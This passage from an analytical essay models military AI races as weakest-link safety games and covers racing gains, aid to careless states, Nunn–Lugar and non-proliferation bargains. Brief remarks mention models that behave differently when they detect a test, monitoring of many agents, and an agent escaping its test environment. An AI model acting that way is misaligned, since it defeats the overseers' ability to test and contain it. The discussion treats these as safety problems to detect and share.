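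Stafford and colleagues' other main result concerns risk compensation, or taking more risks because an activity has become safer. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move both states from caution to full deployment and raise the overall chance of disaster. A larger cut, say to 2%, would outweigh the change in behaviour. With high enmity, the states are more willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway, so a modest improvement is more likely to help.

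They apply this to fully autonomous weapons. They say major powers had held back from fielding these weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons are good enough even though much of the danger remains.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The better-performing state usually wins, but how reliably it wins depends on a parameter called decisiveness. In an even race with a decisiveness of 1, cutting safety by a tenth of its full range raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.5%. With a decisiveness of 5, the same cut raises it to 62%. Because more decisive races reward cutting safety more, they are usually more dangerous.

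Adding luck also qualifies the finding about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is large and cut safety sharply if it is small. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, open information is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6. Above that, it is safer for each state to know only its own capabilities.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the dangers of ignorance about a rival's capabilities. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their error, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

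| Model | Whose safety determines the disaster | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's | Enmity lowers safety, and in most cases so do extra competitors |
| Stafford and colleagues | That of any state that deploys | Capable laggards gamble if enmity is high, and small safety improvements can backfire |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's, or in a variant a weighted average of both states' | Safety falls when small leads are decisive, and openness helps only when they are not |

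### Which results hold under a weakest-link rule

In a race for a single decisive system, only the winner's safety matters, but if several armed forces field AI agents for years, the least careful one could determine the outcome. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where each team knows its own capability, the most capable team always wins and is also the most careful, because its lead lets it take more care and still win. In the example with a 33% risk, the loser's safety level averages a third. If the teams had made the same choices but the less careful team's safety had determined the outcome, the risk would have been 67%. The teams would choose somewhat differently under that rule, but the comparison shows how much danger a model can miss by counting only the winner's safety.

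Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to a weakest-link rule in a variant where the loser's safety also counts. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its own capability, their formula implies that states choose 45% less safety when both states' safety counts equally than when only the winner's does. Each state chooses less because its safety partly benefits its rival. This is ordinary free riding under a rule that averages the two states' safety, and it does not carry over to a strict weakest link. Their other explanation is that the loser tends to be the less capable state and to have cut more corners. This does carry over, because a weakest-link rule gives the loser's safety all the weight.

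The effects of enmity and decisiveness remain, because both affect the racing gain, *r*. This is roughly how much one unit of safety changes the chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. Reconciliation between two rivals lowers the second factor. The first is low if skipping a few tests makes little difference to who wins, either because one side is far ahead or because the outcome depends largely on luck.

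Risk compensation also still applies under military competition, because it concerns each state's decision about its own systems. If a state was going to field a dangerous agent anyway, a method that cuts the risk from 8% to 4% is a clear gain. But if the state had kept the agent in the laboratory because of the 8% risk, and fields it once the method is available, the risk it contributes rises from zero to 4%, and it may become the weakest link. This is a reason to be cautious about sharing safety methods with a less careful state, though a weak one if that state is already determined to field the system.

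In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team worries less about its own safety when there are many teams, because it is unlikely to win. Under a weakest-link rule, a state's carelessness matters whether or not it wins, but more states are still a problem because each must be confident that all the others will be careful.

The results on information need the most careful interpretation because the formal models concern knowledge of *capabilities*, which can reveal that a race is close and so raise *r*. In the assurance game, states need to know one another's *safety levels*, and that knowledge raises their confidence without necessarily telling them who is ahead. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice, since a record of how thoroughly a state has tested a weapon will usually reveal something about what the weapon can do.

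### How large the racing gain is

Nobody has measured *r* for a real armed force. The closest attempt to estimate something like it is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three civilian laboratories competing for a commercial prize. The laboratories share the risk of catastrophe because a disaster at any of them destroys every laboratory's stake. In the main scenario, they race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%.

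Gan attributes the gap in risk to two causes. Each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others, and each wants to beat them. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap, or 69% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. These shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. The racing gain would therefore be at least as important as the ordinary externality, or close to it.

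These percentages come from scenario inputs, not from observation. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If they would actually put in less, the calculated strength would be lower. A commercial prize is also a poor guide to a military one, which might be worth far more in a war and far less in peacetime.

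Past military decisions are better evidence that *r* can be substantial. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war, but he accepted that risk to the whole world because he wanted to be sure that his forces could respond in time even if they lost contact with him.

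American policy now puts great weight on speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, ordered its forces to adopt AI faster. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and restrictions on data sharing, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for independent military testing.

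Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment". Readers in AI safety will take it to mean whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but the passage is about management, so it could also mean agreement among offices. On either reading, Hegseth judged delay to be a greater risk than unfinished preparation. He asked for regular measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, but the unclassified text doesn't require any measurement of failures or near misses.

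Other officials have taken a similar position. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Under Secretary Emil Michael thinks the department deployed too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, opens the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by telling every leader to "dismantle barriers".

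These statements are good evidence that American leaders believe *r* is large, and weaker evidence that it is. Much of the memorandum covers office software, data catalogues and hiring, where speed poses little danger to other countries. But its projects also include AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and it does not put them on a separate, slower track. Legal requirements remain in force, and Hegseth said in his speech that the department would use AI securely and lawfully.

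The evidence on China is thinner. Stafford and colleagues note that the Chinese state has invested heavily in domestic chip production, and that both the Chinese and US governments want to lead in the most advanced semiconductors. This spending shows that China wants to compete, but not how much testing its armed forces would give up to get ahead, so a planner in Washington who assumes the worst is guessing.

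Critics of race arguments point out that such guesses have been wrong before, as in the missile race. Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival stops being a threat. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but the project continued partly because of fear of a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. They also warn against hype, because a government that wrongly believes progress is rapid and certain will cut safety for an advantage that may not exist.

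A public claim that speed matters most can do harm even if the racing gain, *r*, is small. When *r* is 0.5, two states are still in an assurance game, and each will be careful if it is more than 83% sure that the other will be. A Chinese official who reads that the Pentagon regards testing as a blocker has reason to be less sure that the United States will be careful. If China's confidence falls below 83%, its best response is to cut its own testing, which would seem to confirm Washington's fears.

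### Armed forces' own reasons to test

An unreliable weapon harms its owner directly, in addition to the shared risk considered so far, and commanders who have been let down by one system will be slow to trust the next. A state that skips tests may therefore gain time but lose effectiveness, and in some cases *r* could be negative.

Armed forces have sometimes held back from using weapons that could harm their own side. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons partly because they are quite likely to infect the user, and that this risk has restrained states more than a rather weak treaty has. The same logic should apply to a cyber agent that is as likely to shut down its owner's networks as the enemy's.

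Speed and reliability can also go together. The American memorandum calls for continuous field trials, operator feedback within days, and frequent updates. When faults appear often and do limited damage, this may well produce a better weapon than a long certification process that ends before anyone has used the system in realistic conditions.

But the record suggests that self-interest is an unreliable safeguard when competition is intense. The United States modernised its aircraft rapidly during the Second World War, and according to a figure that Stafford and colleagues take from Danzig, aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, so the first escape evidently did not lead to adequate precautions. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in software development contribute to military accidents,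 discusses the navigation software on the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a merchant ship near Singapore in 2017 even though the navy had every reason to want its ships to steer properly.

Stafford and colleagues tested this in a version of their model where a failure harms only the state that deployed the technology, and their main results still held. The risk of harm to itself gives each state a reason to be careful and reduces its gain from racing, but the reward for winning still pushes both states to take greater risks than either would without a competitor. One pressure to race disappears, because neither state needs to hurry to prevent a disaster by the other.

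### Whether those reasons reach rare global failures

During training, commanders will discover a fault that occurs once in 100 missions and have it repaired. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 missions will probably not appear until it causes a catastrophe, and a good safety record before then is almost no evidence that the fault is absent.

The two kinds of fault look very different to a defence ministry, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a system will fly 1,000 missions and that each test run costs 20,000 dollars. An ordinary fault appears in one mission in 100 and costs the owner 10 million dollars each time, or about 100 million in total. For 6 million dollars, the ministry can run 300 tests and have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so the tests easily pay for themselves.

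Now suppose that a different fault appears in one mission in 100,000 and would cost the world $2 trillion, with 5% of that falling on the ministry that owns the system. Over 1,000 missions, the expected loss is about $20 billion for the world, including $1 billion for the ministry. To have a 95% chance of seeing this fault, the ministry would need 300,000 test runs, which cost $6 billion. The world would benefit from this testing, but the ministry would spend more than it could expect to save, even before counting any gain from racing.

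In practice, engineers would search for such a fault by running cheap simulations, giving the system unusual situations and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. This costs less than repeating the same mission, perhaps much less, but it works best against failures that someone has already imagined. It also requires staff and time that the ministry could spend on faults its commanders complain about.

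Some rare failures do concern commanders directly. The most important are probably false alarms of an attack. *Machine Failing* notes that accidents with computerised early-warning systems caused several nuclear near misses during the Cold War. A false alarm could destroy the state that acted on it, so its leaders have a strong interest in preventing one. They have much less interest in preventing harm that falls mainly on other countries.

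The stability condition can include the owner's interest. Let *m* be the military value to a state of one more unit of its own safety, through better reliability. Common care is then stable if

*b* + *m* ≥ *c* + *r*.

Take *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *r* = 2, the case in which care collapsed. Suppose the first six units of safety are tests that also make the weapon more reliable, each worth an extra 1.5 to the state that runs it, and the last four deal only with rare failures that would mostly harm others. Up to level 6, a state that cuts a unit gains 4 and loses 4.5, so any common level from 0 to 6 is stable. Above 6, it still gains 4 but loses only 3. If states coordinate on the best level they can sustain, they stop at 6. Their weapons would work well in ordinary use, but no state would have tested for the failures that endanger everyone.

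## Unequal states and help for the least careful

States differ in how much safety they want. A country whose hospitals and power grids depend on connected computers has more to lose from a runaway cyber agent, and a country with many trained engineers can test its own agents more cheaply. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the state that wants the least safety sets the level for everyone, so the others may gain by helping it do more.

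### Why the lower preferred level decides

Suppose one state would choose a safety level of at most 2 and another would go as high as 6. The first state matches the second up to 2 and stays at 2 if the second goes higher. The second matches the first up to 6. In his 1985 correction, Hirshleifer drew these responses as reaction curves, which show each side's best choice for every choice the other might make. The curves overlap from 0 to the lower preferred level, and he took the top of that overlap, here 2, as the equilibrium.

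Raising effort from 2 towards 6 benefits the keen state but harms the reluctant one. The keen state may gain more than the reluctant one loses, and Hirshleifer placed the efficient level in this range, assuming that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. His hope that the weakest-link rule would cause little underprovision therefore applies best to states that want similar amounts of safety. Brooks describes the extreme case on the island, where one resident values protection too little to build any sea wall. His neighbour then doesn't build one either, however much the neighbour fears the sea.

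An example with three states shows how much they can lose. State *i* now gets

*b*ᵢ × min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) − (*c*ᵢ/2) × *x*ᵢ²,

so that costs rise faster as a state becomes more careful. Another small step costs *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ per unit and brings in *b*ᵢ if the others match it, so the state's preferred level is *b*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ. Let every *c*ᵢ be 1, and let *b* be 6 for a keen state, 4 for a middling one and 2 for a reluctant one. Their preferred levels are then 6, 4 and 2.

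Any common level from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium by Cornes and Hartley's theorem, and 2 is the best of them. The total payoff at a common level *x* is 12*x* − 1.5*x*², which is highest at *x* = 4. The last column of the table shows the outcome if the other two states pay half of the reluctant state's safety costs, with the keen state paying 3 and the middling one 1.

| State | Payoff at level 2 | Payoff at level 4, no help | Payoff at level 4, with help |
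|---|---|---|---|
| Keen (*b* = 6) | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Middling (*b* = 4) | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reluctant (*b* = 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | 24 |

Moving from 2 to 4 raises the total by 6 but leaves the reluctant state worse off by 2, so it will refuse unless the others compensate it.

An unconditional cash gift doesn't raise the reluctant state's safety level above 2. However large the gift, the next unit of safety would still cost the state more than that unit is worth to it, so it keeps the money. If donors instead pay half of its safety costs, each unit costs it half as much, and its preferred level doubles to 4. Safety at that level costs 8, of which the donors pay 4. The donors gain 8 from the higher level, so they end up 4 better off, and the reluctant state ends up 2 better off.

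The donors could spend less by paying the reluctant state just over 2, enough to cover its loss, on condition that it reaches level 4. But they would then have to measure its safety level, whereas to share its costs they need only check how much it spends and on what. Such help raises the highest level that the three states can sustain from 2 to 4, but they could still settle lower if they doubt one another.

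Help also brings back free riding, this time among the donors. The reluctant state doesn't care who pays its safety costs, so the donors' contributions add together. The keen state could pay the whole 4 and still be 2 better off than before, and the middling state would then gain 2 without paying anything.

Donors may also be able to protect themselves instead of paying. Brooks's nervous resident can wall off his own half of the square island with three sides of wall. He would therefore pay up to nearly three-quarters of the cost of a four-sided wall around the whole island, leaving his neighbour to pay for little more than one side instead of two. If he could protect himself more cheaply, he would offer less. Likewise, a state that can easily isolate its power grid will offer less towards a careless state's testing.

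### Three reasons for wanting little safety

States can prefer level 2 for different reasons. One state may have a lot to lose but few engineers, so *b* is 6 and *c* is 3. Another may test as cheaply as anyone but have few networks that a runaway agent could damage, so *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. A third may have as much to lose as the keen state but think a catastrophe is a third as likely as it is, and so act as if *b* were 2. All three stop at level 2, and an outsider who saw only their test programmes could not tell them apart.

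The state with few engineers needs capacity. Training, test equipment and ready-made methods lower its *c*, and if they lower it to 1, the state will want level 6 without further payment. Warning the state about the danger would achieve little, since it already believes the danger is real.

The state with little at stake needs an incentive to take more care, as well as information and training. It understands the danger and could test more, but most of the benefit would go to other countries. Those countries have to compensate it for taking care or make something else it wants, such as trade, conditional on care. They have to keep doing so because the state's own interest doesn't change.

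The state that doubts the risk needs evidence. If its *b* is really 6, moving from 2 to 6 together with the others would raise its payoff from 10 to 18, so it would need no compensation once it was convinced. Donors could pay it instead, but a persuasive test result might bring about the same change without payment. A government that thinks the problem is imaginary is also likely to spend safety money on whatever satisfies the donor most cheaply. Its view is not necessarily foolish, since researchers still disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophic loss of control.

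A real government may fit all three descriptions at once. It also has a reason to misreport which one fits, because it can get money by saying it is poor and may be threatened if it admits it is indifferent.

### Money or help in kind

In the three-state example, cash failed because extra wealth did not make the reluctant state want more safety. But poor countries often spend more on protection as they become richer. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) analyses a model in which a rich and a poor country each want to spend a fixed share of their wealth on a weakest-link good. The rich country may give the poor one cash or contribute directly to the poor country's part of the good. The paper also tests the model on students.

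The table applies their formulas to two countries with a combined wealth of 120, each of which wants to spend half its wealth on safety.

| Poor country's wealth | Help from the rich country | Poor country's own spending on safety | Shared safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 16 in cash | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 16 in kind | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 in cash | 20 | 20 |
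| 20 | 25 in kind | 0 | 25 |

A selfish rich country would choose to give these amounts. With the less poor recipient, it makes no difference whether the help comes as cash or as tests. If the rich country supplies 16 units' worth of tests, the poor country cuts its own safety budget from 12 to 4 and spends the savings on something else. The aid raises the level of safety by only 8, the same as cash would. Economists call this neutrality.

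Help in kind works better than cash with the poorer recipient. The rich country supplies all 25 units of testing itself, more than the poor country would have bought with the same resources. The poor country cannot cut its own spending on testing below zero, and it cannot turn tests into roads or tanks. Both countries prefer this to the cash transfer.

Lei and colleagues then ran the game with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Pairs of students stayed together for 30 rounds and shared 10 units of wealth in each, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The researchers chose payoffs for which theory predicted the same result with either split and either kind of help. But cash produced more of the good and higher total earnings under the milder split, while help in kind produced more of both under the wider one. The pairs generally fell short of the efficient level.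 Richer students who could choose between the two forms preferred to give in kind under either split, although this was not always in their interest.

The students could not attach conditions to their gifts, whereas donors of real aid usually can. The preference for giving in kind still seems likely to carry over to governments, since a parliament will more readily vote for testing equipment than for a payment to a foreign defence ministry. Lei and colleagues also report an earlier theoretical result by Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler, that cash can leave both countries better off when both produce the good equally efficiently. Countries are probably not equally efficient at producing test software, which a leading state could copy for others at almost no cost. They may be closer to equal in the daily supervision of systems in the field, where a recipient's own officers know their units better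 than a visiting adviser does.

### When states are unsure of one another's costs

The models so far have assumed that every state knows what the others want. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, assume instead that each player knows only its own costs. They find that when one player's costs are likely to be lower, every player benefits.

The reasoning appears in an earlier draft, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011), which begins with two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. The enemy will target whichever country guards its weapons less well, and could then attack either country. Each country holds back because the other may have high costs and guard its weapons poorly, in which case extra guards of its own would be wasted.

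In one of their examples, the benefit of another unit is 1 − *G*, where *G* is the level already reached, and costs per unit lie between 0 and 1. A state with a cost of 0.25 that was sure of its partner would go up to 0.75, where benefit and cost are equal. If it sees only a 50% chance that the partner's cost is lower than its own, and so only a 50% chance that the partner will go at least as high, it stops at 0.5, where 0.5 × (1 − *G*) = 0.25. If better methods then become available to both states and raise that chance to 75%, a state whose own cost remains 0.25 goes up to two-thirds, only because it has more confidence in its partner.

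But cheaper safety does not always help. Suppose each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a state with cost *c*, the probability that its partner will go as high is then *c*. Another unit is worth *c* × (1 − *G*) to that state, which is never more than the cost, so neither state does anything. The average cost here is one half. In the same family of examples, an average cost of two-thirds also leads to no effort, so a programme that lowered the average from two-thirds to one half would be wasted. Lowering it further, to one third, would raise the expected level from 0 to one third. Barbieri and Malueg warn in their 2019 article that technology transfer may be futile when costs are not spread in the right way. For donors, this is an argument against programmes that make safety only a little cheaper and leave every state doubting the others.

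### Smallpox, Soviet warheads and permissive action links

The last smallpox campaigns are the best-known case of countries paying to strengthen the weakest links. By 1967, when the World Health Organization began its final effort, rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but were still vaccinating against imported cases. The effort cost about $300 million over the next thirteen years. International donors gave roughly $100 million, partly as vaccine, and the countries where smallpox still circulated paid the rest. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the world has since saved more than a billion dollars a year.

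Donors hesitated even at that price. In 1966 the organisation's member states approved the first annual budget, of 2.4 million dollars, by only two votes, and the campaign was often short of money. Each donor would have benefited just as much from eradication if the others had paid for it. In other ways the case was easy, because the recipients wanted to be rid of smallpox, nobody could use the vaccine against the donors, and everyone could stop paying once the disease was gone.

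American aid to secure Soviet weapons is a closer parallel to military AI, because the recipient had recently been an enemy. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on dismantling and guarding Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons. The programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, received between $300 million and $500 million in most later years. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, though diplomacy and security assurances played a large part in that.

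Nunn–Lugar dealt mainly with a lack of capacity. Russia's government wanted to keep its warheads from thieves but could barely pay the guards. American contractors delivered most of the help as equipment and services, which made the aid harder to divert. The program needed the consent of both governments. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, when it was richer and relations were much worse.

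The closest technical parallel is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea because they reasoned that an unauthorised Soviet launch would be a disaster for Americans too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer.

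Such sharing has been rare in some periods and routine in others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four American decisions. The United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and more complex technology with Russia from the mid-1990s. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000. Ding's explanation is that enemies can share a simple idea in a speech or a short conversation, but sharing a complex system requires specialists to work together for a long time. The specialists have to trust each other enough to pass on practical know-how and know each other well enough to avoid giving away weapon designs. American and Russian weapons laboratories had built up such contacts. American and Chinese laboratories had begun to, but the work stopped amid allegations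 of Chinese espionage.

If Ding is right, the kind of AI safety measure matters as much as relations between the states. A rule that an agent must stop when it loses contact with its operators is easy to explain to a rival, but methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test require data, computing power and experienced people. RAND similarly concludes from the nuclear case that contacts between experts now may determine whether governments can cooperate later.

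### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

All these programmes helped a state handle dangerous technology it already had. A leading state might instead offer help to a less advanced one on condition that it gives up the most dangerous work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact between a leader and a laggard in AI research.

In each period of their model, either state can pay to do research, which may bring a useful discovery or cause a failure that hurts both states. The race ends when one state reaches a breakthrough, which brings it a lasting gain and the other a lasting loss. Neither knows how far away the breakthrough is. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing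 for good.

The leader gains a clear path to the breakthrough, and the laggard keeps receiving working technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses methods the leader has already tried.

The pact works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. When everyday advances are valuable enough, even a laggard too far behind to win keeps researching unless it gets a deal. The leader will offer one only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind that it would rather not race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share.

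Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In the same example, if losing the race is less harmful, the pact doesn't work at any gap. The laggard would be content to give up, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to accept the pact's terms to avoid one.

Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing knowledge may work when paying cash does not. If the leader pays the laggard in cash to stay out, the gap widens every year until the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader then stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume research shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the leader never starts paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to carry out its threat to compete. This advantage is greatest when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. In other cases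 cash works too, and sometimes only cash does.

A pact can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager model a laggard that can do research in secret, though a failure may expose it. They find that in some cases the laggard still prefers to comply because it is too unlikely to win for secret research to be worthwhile. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can still agree in their model on a fixed schedule of transfers, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to hand over and end the pact by mistake.

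The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but countries that could have built their own objected to being permanently divided into those with nuclear weapons and those without. The final text of 1968 added a commitment to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. The International Atomic Energy Agency also advises countries new to nuclear technology on preventing reactor accidents and guarding fuel, so the bargain improves safety as well as limiting weapons.

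The treaty's success is less certain than it appears from those numbers. Alliances with a nuclear power also persuaded countries to do without their own weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge a historian's argument that the United States had not committed itself to such a trade when it ratified the treaty. They also acknowledge studies that found recipients of civilian nuclear help more likely to seek weapons, though one of these found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Major suppliers began to insist on such commitments after India's 1974 nuclear test.

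For military AI, the most doubtful assumption is that knowledge the leader has tested is safe when the laggard uses it. A cyber agent that is safe under the leader's permissions and supervision may not be safe under someone else's. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will reach the decisive technology first, which is hard for a government that fears what the rival would do with it. The model seems to fit a middle-ranking power that wants useful military or civilian AI better than a power that hopes to lead.

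### Safety methods that make weapons better

A donor's help may also make the recipient's weapons more effective. In the three-state example, the donors gain 4 from sharing the reluctant state's costs. If the methods they supplied also gave that state a military advantage that reduced the donors' payoff by 5, they would refuse to help, even though helping would make the world safer.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that the overlap also runs the other way, because some safety measures work only with capable systems. A state may need a strong model to monitor thousands of agents, so helping it do so could mean giving it the model. Even a permissive action link has some military value, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons among more units. A state may also be tempted to deploy a system it had kept in the laboratory once it has a way to make that system safer.

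RAND recommends avoiding technical cooperation with China where possible and concentrating on procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. These procedures reveal little about how to build a better model, but they also help less with a fault that nobody knows how to fix. The advice is therefore most useful where the recipient's problem is organisational rather than technical. Technical measures that overlap little with building better models, such as shut-off mechanisms, are a middle option between procedures and full cooperation.

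### Rivals' distrust of what they are given

The recipient also has reasons to be suspicious. A defence ministry that installs a rival's monitoring software might be letting that rival see its operations or disable its weapons in a crisis. Pakistani officials reportedly had this worry about American locks for their nuclear weapons, and Pakistan developed its own locks.

The donor can reduce this problem by supplying ideas instead of finished products. The recipient then builds its own version and knows what is inside. Published code is a partial substitute, though most inspectors could miss a flaw in a very complicated program. But a state with few engineers, which needs finished tools the most, is the least able to build or check them. Its best source may be a supplier that neither side regards as an enemy.

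Distrust can also make warnings harder to believe. If American officials tell China that a class of agents is too dangerous to deploy, a Chinese planner has to consider whether they mean it or want China to fall behind. China wouldn't have to trust the officials if it could reproduce their evidence in its own laboratory, or if it could see the United States following its own warning at some disadvantage to itself.

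### Staying careless in order to be paid

If careless states receive help, a state may prefer to look careless. Suppose that the middling state in the example, which would choose level 4 at its own expense, pretends to want only 2. At level 2 it gets 6 a year instead of 8. If the others then agree to pay half of its safety costs, it gets 12 a year at level 4. By pretending for one year, it would lose 2 that year and gain an extra 4 in every later year, but the whole world would face a higher risk while it pretended.

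The weakest-link rule gives states some reason not to exaggerate their costs, since a state that lowers the common level also endangers itself. Without payments, this can be enough to make states honest. In Barbieri and Malueg's draft, players can tell one another their exact costs and then all choose the level that the player with the highest cost prefers. Nobody gains by lying, because exaggeration only brings the level below what the liar wants. Adding a subsidy for high costs would give players a reason to exaggerate.

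Donors can limit the temptation by basing help on facts that a state can't easily change to get more of it, such as national income. They can also offer the same terms to every state in a class, including those that are already careful, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for developing countries. This costs more, because some of the money pays for tests that states would have run anyway. Paying for safety that the donor can confirm is better than paying to end a danger, because a state could create a new danger to get paid again. A donor who refuses all such payments avoids blackmail but also leaves the honest poor state at level 2.

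### When the least careful state is a great power

Help has most clearly succeeded when recipients lacked money or skills, but great powers have both. In the model of Lei and colleagues, if each country wants to spend half its wealth on the public good, the richer one gains from giving to the poorer one only if the poorer one has less than a third of their combined wealth. China's economy is well over a third of the American and Chinese total, so by this reckoning neither country has a selfish reason to give to the other.

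The main obstacle for a great power is more likely to be the racing gain. Suppose it would choose level 6 without rivalry, with *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, but each unit of care also means giving up a military advantage worth 4. It then behaves as if *b* were 2 and stops at level 2. To bring it back to level 6 by subsidy, others would have to pay it the full value of the advantage, 4 for every unit of care. Its rival has the most to gain from its restraint, but no parliament is likely to vote for such a payment. The rival could more plausibly offer to restrain itself in return.

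It is also unclear which great power would need help. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on such measures. The record surprised him, and it is evidence against the assumption that the less open country is always less careful. But the operators of airliners and reactors, unlike militaries developing weapons, are not racing to deploy before a rival. The United States has ordered its armed forces to treat slow testing as an obstacle. If American systems turned out to be the most dangerous, most of the usual donors would be American allies, which could offer little that the Pentagon could not buy itself.

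Great powers have nevertheless learned from each other. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the diplomatic opening of the 1970s, the United States led in nuclear science, power and safety and was keen to resume contact, while China was a latecomer eager to learn. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing, with laboratories and training facilities, which opened in 2016.

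Such cooperation is harder between near equals. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for talks that NTI organised with two Chinese institutions. These meetings maintain the personal contacts that Ding considers necessary for sharing anything complicated, but they cannot change what either government thinks it would gain by racing.

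Evidence is probably the most useful thing one great power could give another. A record of how an American agent got out of its test environment would help Chinese engineers look for the same fault in their own systems, and it might persuade officials who doubt that the danger is real. It would cost almost nothing to copy. But it would also show China where American systems fail, so the Pentagon would have to weigh the risk that China would attack that weakness against the risk that a Chinese agent would have the same fault.

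## Agreements, common standards and verification

A government that would restrain its own armed forces if its rival did the same needs an agreement with that rival. In an assurance game, the agreement only has to make each state confident that the others will be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence is not enough, so the agreement also has to punish carelessness or pay states to be careful.

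### What an agreement has to do

In the earlier assurance game with a racing gain of 0.5, a state is careful if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will be careful too. A common standard helps because both sides then know what level to aim for, as the students in Vienna did when they knew the threshold.

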